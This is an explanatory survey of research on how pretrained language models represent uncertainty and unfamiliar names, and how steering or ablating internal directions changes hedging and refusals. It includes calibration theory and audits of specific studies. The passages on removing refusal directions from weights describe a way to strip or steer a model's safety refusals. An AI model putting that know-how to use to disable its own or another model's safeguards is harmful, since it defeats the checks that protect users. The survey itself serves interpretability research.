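# Risk and Uncertainty Representations in Pretrained Language Models Before Safety Tuning

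## How a pretrained model is built, read and steered

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network on a very large body of text until it predicts the next piece well. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The base model is the model before post-training, trained only to predict text. Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and answer cautiously.

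A finished assistant often hedges, marking a claim as uncertain with wording such as "might" or "I am not sure". It also refuses some requests, either because it lacks the information (a knowledge refusal) or because the request is harmful (a safety refusal). Some research suggests that pretraining forms most of the internal states behind these behaviors, and that safety tuning mostly links them to the assistant's responses. Researchers have found states inside base models that track uncertainty or harmfulness, and have elicited hedging and refusal by adding to such states.

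### From predicting text to assisting

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a training document it produces a probability distribution over the next token, and the training procedure changes the model's weights so as to lower

loss = −log p(the token that actually follows | all the tokens before it),

averaged over the whole corpus. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 for the correct token costs 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. Truth, usefulness and safety do not appear in the formula. They matter only so far as they make a continuation more likely in the text at hand.

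A model needs more than word statistics to reach low loss. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post by researchers at Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To predict the next digits, a model needs the procedure for multiplying. The post adds that a model needs some picture of the writers' goals and styles to continue a forum thread well. That picture includes how sure each writer sounds, which is one reason to expect pretraining to produce some representation of uncertainty.

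A pretrained model continues the text it is given, and the continuation may not be an answer. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported an example from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the line would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, the post-trained version, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

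A base model will act as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt makes an assistant's reply the most likely next text. The usual method is to format the prompt as a dialogue. *The persona selection model* cites a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Because a prompt can change the model's behavior without changing its weights, a report that a base model "does not refuse" means little without the prompt that was used.

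Post-training makes the model act as an assistant by default. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how human labelers wrote demonstrations of good answers for InstructGPT and ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. More recent pipelines keep this outline and add stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, divides base-model training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to long documents. Supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues comes next, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduced that recipe without the reinforcement learning, using 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

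Post-trained models also receive each request inside a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models have not been systematically trained on these markers, but their pretraining data may contain chatbot transcripts. *Base LLMs refuse too* could rule out this contamination for LLaMA 1 7B only because that model's data predates ChatGPT.

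### Reading the residual stream

For every token, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a code for the token. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what each layer writes unless a later layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

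Within a layer there are two additions. An attention step brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step (the MLP) then works on the one position:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Anything that influences the prediction must therefore reach that position first.

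A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies, such as truth or harmfulness. That models store properties in this way is a hypothesis, widely held and well supported for some properties, and the simplest method of finding a direction takes it for granted. One collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, records the residual stream at the same layer and position for all of them, and subtracts one average from the other:

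d = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it)

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) lists this difference in means among the primary methods for finding steering directions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, once for each layer and each template position after the instruction. They then picked the vector that worked best on separate validation data. They note that both the vector's direction and its length are informative, since the length is the distance between the two averages. One weakness of the method is that if the harmful instructions are also longer or ruder than the harmless ones, d will reflect those differences too.

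A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. It usually computes a weighted sum of them, w·x + b, and returns "yes" above a threshold. How much we can learn about the model from a successful probe depends on the controls. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) held out whole groups of related texts, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a topic, and reran the procedure with shuffled labels. He also trained classifiers on word and letter counts. If these classifiers do as well as the probe, the property can be read from the surface of the text, and finding it in the activations is unsurprising.

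Both methods need labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder does without them. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rebuild the residual stream from a large stock of parts while using few of them at a time. In the version that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used, an encoder turns x into a longer list of activations a(x), most of which are zero because each unit stays off below a threshold that it has learned. A decoder then rebuilds x from those that remain:

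x ≈ a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + bias

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty of λ times the number of active units. Each unit is called a latent, and latent j has its own direction d_j. A researcher names a latent based on the texts on which it is active. A name such as "unknown person" is an interpretation and can be wrong.

### Steering, with a small example

Because layers communicate by addition, an experimenter can add something too. Steering means changing the residual stream while the model runs:

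x_new = x + αd

Here d is a direction from any of the methods above, and α sets how much of it is added. For a sparse autoencoder latent, as Ferrando and colleagues note, this is equivalent to increasing that latent's activation by α. Adding the direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on the direction, researchers ablate it, which means removing the activations' component along d.

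In an invented example, the residual stream has only two dimensions. Uncertain sentences average (1.8, 0.5) and certain ones average (0.2, 0.5), so the difference in means is d = (1.6, 0). A probe classifies a sentence as uncertain when its first coordinate exceeds 1.0, the midpoint between the two averages. The probe therefore classifies a sentence at (0.3, 0.5) as certain. Adding αd with α = 1 moves the sentence to (1.9, 0.5), which the probe classifies as uncertain. With α = 0.25, it moves only to (0.7, 0.5) and stays below the threshold. With α = 3, it moves to (5.1, 0.5), far beyond either average.

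The probe's result had to change because of the arithmetic, so the change doesn't show that steering affects the model's output. If the later layers choose the next word from the second coordinate alone, the steered model will write exactly what it would have written without steering.

Steering strength varies widely between studies. Arditi and colleagues added their difference-in-means vector once, at one layer and at every token. Ferrando and colleagues chose α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector in the layers they steered. A push of that size could disturb a model in any direction, so they also steered with ten random latents at the same strength for comparison. Laubrock measured his steps in standard deviations of the natural spread along the direction, usually two, and checked how many of the shifted states stayed within the range that ordinary texts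 produce. Comparing α alone across papers is not very informative, because the important quantity is how far steering moves a state from its normal range.

### Readable, used, expressed

Three claims about a property such as uncertainty are easy to confuse. The first is that the property is readable, meaning a probe can recover it from the activations. The second is that the model uses it, meaning a change in the representation changes what the model computes next. The third is that the model expresses it in words a reader would recognise as a hedge or a refusal.

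Readability is the easiest to show and implies the least. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) notes that probes measure correlation between representations and labels, not causal influence. Laubrock gave six base models and their post-trained versions true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes recovered the truth at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use that information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 needed no correction, so this gap is not a general feature of base models. Post-training also does not always close such gaps. When the same models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, post-training made their answers worse, on average, at telling the two apart.

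Uncertainty can also shape a model's computation without appearing in its output. When asked for a date, a model may spread its probability over a dozen years and then print one of them without a "perhaps", so a reader could not tell that it was uncertain. A model can also easily print "I may be wrong" as a stock phrase after a certain kind of question, whatever its internal state.

A dormant representation is information that can be read from the activations and has little effect on the output in a given setting, but changes the output when someone amplifies it. Suppose that in the two-dimensional model the later layers produce a hedge only when the first coordinate exceeds 3. A typical uncertain sentence, at 1.8, passes the probe's threshold of 1.0, but the model's output is still confident. Adding d once raises the coordinate to 3.4 and makes the model hedge, so the representation of uncertainty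 was dormant.

The words "in a given setting" matter because dormancy depends on the kind of prompt as well as the model. A base model may hedge freely when it continues a hesitant forum post but may not hedge when given a bare quiz question. The amount of steering also matters. In the same toy model, adding d twice moves a typical certain sentence from 0.2 to 3.4. The model then hedges about something it had represented as certain, which is one reason for doubt about what steering proves.

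### The argument from dormancy

With these terms, the case for a modest view of safety tuning runs as follows.

- Premise 1: base models represent uncertainty and risk.
- Premise 2: in assistant-like settings, these representations have little effect on the output.
- Premise 3: steering along them yields hedging or refusal.
- Conclusion: safety tuning mainly connects or strengthens what pretraining built.

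The idea that post-training draws on what a model learned in pretraining is older than the experiments. In 2022 OpenAI suggested that its training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. Its reason was that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Zhou and colleagues named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. In Laubrock's summary, a model learns what it knows during pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of a response. Ferrando and colleagues write that "finetuning often repurposes existing mechanisms". OpenAI's argument is weaker for safety behavior. Using little compute and data limits how many facts a model can pick up, but a model might learn to refuse certain requests from very few examples, whether or not the refusals build on anything it learned in pretraining.

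In the toy model, suppose safety tuning lowers the readout's hedging threshold from 3 to 1 and changes nothing else. The model now hedges uncertain sentences, at 1.8, but not certain ones, at 0.2. It already represented the difference between them after pretraining.

But tuning could also have left that threshold at 3, trained the early layers to write a new signal into the second coordinate, and made hedging depend on that signal. Every premise would still be true of the base model, but the conclusion would be false. The argument needs another premise to link the two, because its current premises describe a model before safety tuning and its conclusion is about what the tuning did.

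The most direct evidence linking a base model to its tuned version comes from moving a direction between them. Forward transfer takes a direction found in the base model and uses it in the tuned one. Ferrando and colleagues did this using autoencoders trained on base Gemma 2, whose latents changed the chat model's knowledge refusals. Backward transfer moves a direction from the tuned model into the base model. *Base LLMs refuse too* used it to induce safety refusals in models that had no safety tuning. Similarity between directions is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* studied the direction that separates the assistant's character from other characters a model can play, and found that it looked very similar in base and post-trained models. Its steering experiments used post-trained models, so the base-model finding is only about reading the axis.

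The word "mainly" makes the argument's conclusion one of degree, and the degree may change as developers spend more on post-training. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a companion page to the post, raises the related concern that the characters a model learns in pretraining may explain less of its behaviour when post-training is longer and more intensive. The premise about "uncertainty and risk" also needs separate evidence for each, because a model could have a good internal record of what it does not know and no comparable record of which requests are dangerous, or the other way round.

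## Uncertainty in the probabilities of base models

Researchers can gather some evidence about a base model's uncertainty without access to its activations. The model assigns a probability to everything it might write, and researchers can compare those probabilities with how often its answers are right. If the two agree, the probabilities indicate how likely an answer is to be right, even though its wording may sound certain.

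### Calibration of tokens and of meanings

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that gives 25% to each option on every four-option question is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance. To measure calibration error, researchers typically group predictions by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.02 means an average gap of two percentage points.

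Token calibration applies this test to the probability of the next token. It is most useful when one token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labeled the options with letters and read off the probability of each letter. They used Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration.

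Open questions have no letters to read. A model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of the first token, "The", gives no clue to which city will follow. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper from Apple, therefore measured semantic calibration, which concerns the meaning of whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, drawing each token in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and grouped the answers by meaning. The largest group's share is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and the model counts as right if Paris matches the reference answer. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

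average of (correct − c) over all questions with confidence c = 0,

where "correct" is 1 when the largest group is right and 0 when it is wrong.

### Why a lower loss should bring calibration

The pretraining loss scores tokens, so it is not obvious why it should calibrate meanings. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from what a miscalibrated model would leave unused. Suppose that on a set of yes/no questions a model always puts 70% on its preferred answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its expected loss per question, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

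0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.696.

A coin flip would do slightly better, at 0.693. If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the expected loss would be

0.6 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.4) = 0.673.

The model would lower its loss by 0.023 nats per question, without learning any new facts, if it assigned a probability of 60% wherever it now assigns 70%.

The same rule works for open questions. The model multiplies the probability of every string in its largest group by the same factor, here 0.643, and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the group's share from 70% to 60%. "Paris" and "It's Paris" keep their relative probabilities, so the loss changes only because of the new split between the largest group and everything else, and it again falls by 0.023 nats.

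A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment in a given family would lower its expected loss. The family that matters here contains every rule that raises or lowers the weight of the largest group by an amount that depends only on the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for this family. The core of the proof is short. Let τ(c) be the direction and size of the adjustment at confidence c. For a very small adjustment, the loss changes at the rate

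average of τ(c) × (c − correct).

If confidence exceeds accuracy at some level, a negative adjustment τ at that level lowers the loss. If no adjustment lowers the loss, confidence must equal accuracy at every level, which is the definition of calibration. Because the loss is convex in τ, no large adjustment can lower it if no small one does. The result holds for any model and any way of grouping answers.

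This equivalence does not show that pretraining produces a locally loss-optimal model. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that it does, because a base model will already have made any reduction in loss that it could easily learn. The closest proof they cite is a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments cannot improve the lowest-loss network in a slightly larger class. Real pretraining is not guaranteed to find that network. A practical argument for the conjecture is that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy while the held-out loss gets worse, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident.

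The remaining question is when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot simply turn down all Paris-type answers at once. It has to change the probability of the first token, then the next, so that the final answer means Paris less often. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the right change at each step is

new weight of a token = old probability × [1 + (f − 1) × g],

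where f is the factor for the whole group and g is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if this token comes next. With f = 0.643, the opening token "Paris" has g = 1 and its probability is multiplied by 0.643. "Lyon" has g = 0 and is multiplied by 1. "The" leaves the choice of city as open as before, so g = 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" has lost a seventh of its probability, "Lyon" has gained a third, and "The" is unchanged.

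So a model with access to c and g needs only a little extra arithmetic to correct its confidence. The proof shows that a small circuit for this correction exists, but the claim that training would find it is again a conjecture.

Together, these steps give a testable condition. A base model should be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. The answers do not have to be correct. For example, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia nine times in ten meets the condition if it can predict that it will do so. The argument covers only questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor semantic calibration on TruthfulQA, where Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration over lettered options.

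### Three predictions and their tests

Nakkiran and colleagues drew three predictions from this condition. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Reinforcement learning or preference training can break the calibration, because these methods optimize something other than the pretraining loss. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, can break it too, because the model often cannot predict its answer until it has done the reasoning.

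They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and the mostly competition-level math problems from OpenMathInstruct-2. Every prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a phrase, a sentence or, for math, a chain of thought.

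Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, on trivia and mathematics alike, and it made little difference whether they gave a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the effect of size seems to depend on which calibration one measures. The calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the general pattern, with some extreme values:

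| Qwen3 model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, chain of thought | Post-trained, phrase | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of about 0.95 is only possible if a model gives nearly the same answer all 50 times and that answer is almost always wrong. A calibrated model that cannot solve a problem should give varied answers instead. Qwen3 is unusually bad. For Mixtral 8x7B on the same problems, the largest error in any format, base or post-trained, was 0.527. With a chain of thought, the post-trained Qwen3 models were also much better calibrated than they were without one, and better calibrated than their base versions were with one. So neither post-training nor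 reasoning always harms calibration.

To find out which part of post-training is responsible for miscalibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with a supervised fine-tuned version and a version that was then trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. However, the comparison covers only one model lineage, and DPO lacks the trial-and-error loop of reinforcement learning, so the result is mostly evidence about the loss function.

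Training for reward favors overconfidence. Suppose a model correctly assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and it gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. If it samples in proportion to these probabilities, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives the likelier answer, its average reward is 0.6. Reward alone therefore pushes the model to give the likelier answer every time, even though its original probabilities were correct.

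With a chain of thought, the base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples reached wrong answers. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the model's semantic confidence is 60%, even though its most common answer is correct. With a chain of thought, the post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

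These results for post-training and reasoning are a weak test of the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues gave a condition under which calibration should appear but did not claim that it must fail elsewhere, so well-calibrated post-trained models would also have been compatible with the theory. The base models' direct answers were a stronger test, as was an attempt to measure the condition itself. To measure it, the researchers added LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights, to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to produce each model's usual final answers to GSM8K questions immediately. For chain-of-thought answers, this meant guessing the final answer without the reasoning. Where the adapter came close to the model's real distribution of answers, the calibration error was also low. The adapters did badly on the chain-of-thought settings and on the smallest model's full-sentence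 answers, and calibration was poor in those cases. The theory predicts this correlation, but the evidence comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

### What is left after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues had already looked briefly at models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The probabilities these models gave to answer letters seemed miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature once made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Temperature is a number that divides all the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. If two options differ by 4 points, the leading one gets 98% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2.5 shrinks the gap to 1.6 points and the leading option's probability to 83%. This correction works only if the raw scores still differ between easy and hard questions, so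 post-training had mostly exaggerated a confidence signal that was still present in those models.

Temperature scaling may help less with later models. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared letter probabilities in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put almost all their probability on one letter for nearly every question. The researchers call this polarization, and temperature cannot repair it when the scores no longer vary in a useful way. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarized, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were calibrated about as well as base models or better. The researchers suspect this is because developers train their models differently, but had no access to the training procedures.

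Their figures for base models depend on a rescaling step. On the prompt they chose, base models assigned the four valid letters only 24% of their probability on average, against 99% for instruction-tuned models. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to sum to 1 before measuring calibration, which improved substantially. Post-training partly teaches models to answer in the requested form, and a fair comparison has to remove that difference first.

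Müller and colleagues also tested long answers to scientific and mathematical questions, with 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Average length ran from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared four measures of confidence:

- a probability that the model states in words;
- P(True), the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct;
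- a product of confidences in the individual tokens;
- answer consistency, the share of the other sampled responses that reach the same conclusion.

Only answer consistency matched accuracy well. P(True) was often close to 1 even when the answer was wrong. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced the measure, had found that it was well calibrated in base models given several examples. The change is consistent with polarization, because P(True) is a token probability.

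The success of answer consistency is harder to reconcile with the miscalibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in post-trained and reasoning models, but the two studies measured different things. For multiple-choice items, Müller and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no judgment on each option separately, and the correct judgment was "no" for three of every four options. Agreement on easy rejections may make the results look better than a comparison between open-ended answers would. One of their summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a model that was underconfident by 20 points in every bin. They also left base models out of this experiment because those models handled long-form questions poorly. Their results show that the spread of a model's answers can still carry useful information about uncertainty after post-training,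 but they do not show how much of that information was there before.

These comparisons don't separate safety tuning from the rest of post-training, but they show that base models' probabilities for direct answers were already a usable measure of confidence before post-training. In several model families, post-training made that confidence harder to read from the probabilities.

### From calibrated answers to an internal representation

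The argument from dormancy requires a representation in the activations, but calibration is a property of outputs averaged over many questions. Nakkiran and colleagues formally claim that a model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own answers. They also suggest, as an intuition, that a calibrated model must "know" how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer before it has settled on the wording. Calibration alone does not establish this, because a model could be calibrated for some other reason. The adapter experiment makes the intuition more plausible, because the calibrated settings were mostly the ones in which the model could learn to predict its own answers.

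"Know" also has a weak meaning here. In the theorem, a model knows its confidence if a small circuit on top of it can compute the value. In the experiment, a model knows its answers if a small adapter can learn to produce them. The adapters changed weights throughout the network and trained on 50 sampled answers per question. Their success shows that the original model needed only a small change to predict its own answers, but not that it was already predicting them. A probe on unchanged activations would be a stricter test.

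An older experiment has the same limitation. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict P(IK), the probability of "I know", from the question alone. The target was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. After training on trivia, the models still predicted to a significant degree which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions they would get right, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source text or a useful hint, even though the models had been trained only on bare questions.

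Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that their result might show only that a model learns how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer itself. To check, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the advantage was modest, and general difficulty could explain much of the models' remaining predictive accuracy.

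P(IK) and the later adapters also predict different things. For the model that usually names Sydney as Australia's capital, a good adapter predicts "Sydney" about 90% of the time, while an accurate P(IK) is close to zero. In a calibrated model, the two predictions agree on average across questions of similar confidence. They can still differ widely on a single question, including when the model is confidently wrong and a warning would be most useful.

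Even if a base model computes its confidence on every question, it may not store that confidence along one direction in its activations. Suppose it assigns 70% to Paris and 30% to Lyon on one question, and 70% to iron and 30% to copper on another. Its activations could represent the two pairs of candidates in unrelated ways. Both sets of probabilities would be correct, and an outside calculation could recover 70% from each, but the two states would have no common feature representing 70% confidence. A probe trained on city questions would then fail on metals, and there would be no general representation of uncertainty for steering to amplify. Finding neurons that scale confidence up or down would not show that such a representation exists, because those neurons could flatten the next-token probabilities without encoding how likely the model is to answer correctly.

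## Internal features that mark what a model does not know

The best-studied candidate for a shared internal feature marks whether a model recognizes a name, which is narrower than confidence. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in base Gemma 2 that separate familiar from unfamiliar names, and the same directions worked for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

### Finding latents for unfamiliar names

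The researchers took the almost 35,000 names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model complete statements about each one's attributes, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore describe what a particular model can recall, not how famous the name is. They are noisy, because a model can guess a song's genre correctly without any knowledge of the song.

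The researchers then read the sparse autoencoder latents at the last token of each name, by which point the model has processed the whole name. Each latent received a separation score:

score for unknown names = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A latent active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. The researchers ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types of names, to find latents that work for all of them. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens, since those could not be specific to names.

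In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then leveled off. The most general latents were also in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The top latent for known names was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the top latent for unknown names was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-name latent on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, the unknown-name latent was active on more titles than the known-name latent in all three models, but in both Gemma models it was inactive on nearly half of them. Some of the new songs may share a title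 with an older song.

The latents might simply track how predictable a name's tokens are, since a famous title is easier to complete than an obscure one. The researchers checked this on ordinary web text and found correlations between activation and token probability of at most 0.067. This is a weak test because the unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.5% of tokens. If we treat the latent as either on or off, the correlation would be only about −0.07 even if average token probability were a full standard deviation lower where it is on. The researchers did find somewhat lower probabilities where the unknown-name latents were active. A latent this selective can't simply measure surprise, but unusual spelling or word order could still contribute to its activity.

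### From an unfamiliar name to a refusal

To test whether the latents affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues switched from the base model to the tuned one, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and added the unknown-name direction at the end of the name and at the template tokens after the question. Gemma 2 2B already refused some of these questions without steering, and steering raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name.

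They also altered the tuned model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, which sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown.

The effects were weaker in the larger models, though Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B refused many questions about unknown names without any steering, so the researchers also tested it on known names. Steering with the unknown-name latent made it refuse more often, and removing that direction made it refuse less often, but steering with the known-name latent did not reduce refusals.

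Attention is part of the mechanism. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", attention heads in the early layers gather information from the name's tokens into its last token. Heads in later layers attend from the end of the sentence to that token and extract attributes. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA".

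These extraction heads pay less attention to unknown names. How much attention a name gets depends on how well its key, a vector computed from the residual stream at that token, matches the query vector computed at the later position. Adding a direction to the residual stream changes the key. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name made the later heads attend to it less, so they would retrieve fewer facts. The known-name direction had the opposite effect. The known-name latent raised attention significantly more than all ten random latents tested in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-name latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-ranked latent did better.

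Lower attention explains why the model fails to retrieve a fact, but not why it declines to answer. A base model that fails to retrieve a birthplace still continues the sentence, most likely with the name of a city. Something in the tuned model must turn failed recognition into a refusal. Recognition also has little influence on the model's answer when it is asked directly whether it knows a name. When asked if it was sure it knew a given name, Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the known-name latent shifted its answer only slightly.

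### What an audit confirmed and disputed

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the work on tuned Gemma 2 2B with the same two latents. They confirmed that the latents separate known from unknown names and that the unknown-name latent strongly steers refusal. They question whether the model relies on these latents without steering.

Che and Li tested this by swapping a latent's value between matched questions. Installation takes the value from a question about an unknown name and writes it into a similar question about a known one. Removal does the reverse. Suppose a model declines 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% about known ones, a contrast of 60 points. If installation raises the 10% to 13%, the latent accounts for a twentieth of the contrast. Che and Li found that swapping either latent transferred only a small fraction of the actual contrast, and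 that the unknown-name latent increased refusals only when pushed beyond its natural range. A separately fitted direction for refusing instructions did have effects at natural values, so the method can detect an effect.

This seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that refusals dropped when they removed the direction from the weights, but both results can hold. The swap changes one value at the name, while the weight change acts at every layer and token, including places where the direction may have other effects.

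The tuned model may also represent familiarity more broadly than one latent does. Che and Li computed a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown names and ran the same tests on it. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction's value had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, which could happen if other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had the stronger effect and installation had a weak one, which would make sense if refusal needs both this direction and something else. The audit is therefore evidence against a single latent being the natural cause of refusal, but it does not rule out a more distributed familiarity signal.

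Che and Li also summarize two other audits from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that detecting a fabricated name and steering refusal can involve different directions. Vicentino found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not improve calibration, while removing several features increased hallucination. This is some evidence that such features matter together even when one alone has little effect.

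### A default refusal that recognition switches off

Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained Anthropic model, suggests how failed recognition might lead a tuned model to refuse. The model completes the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologizes and says it can find no record of him. The name is equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the difference comes from the chat format.

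Researchers traced the chat response with a tool, related to the sparse autoencoder, that estimates how strongly each feature raises or lowers others on a given prompt. Features that are active on nearly any chat prompt directly raise a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default in a chat. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress this default so the model can answer "basketball". An unfamiliar name does not suppress the default, and features for unfamiliar names also push toward a refusal. These features, too, seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

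When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with a word like "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to produce a refusal, and the interventions that worked had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the traced circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

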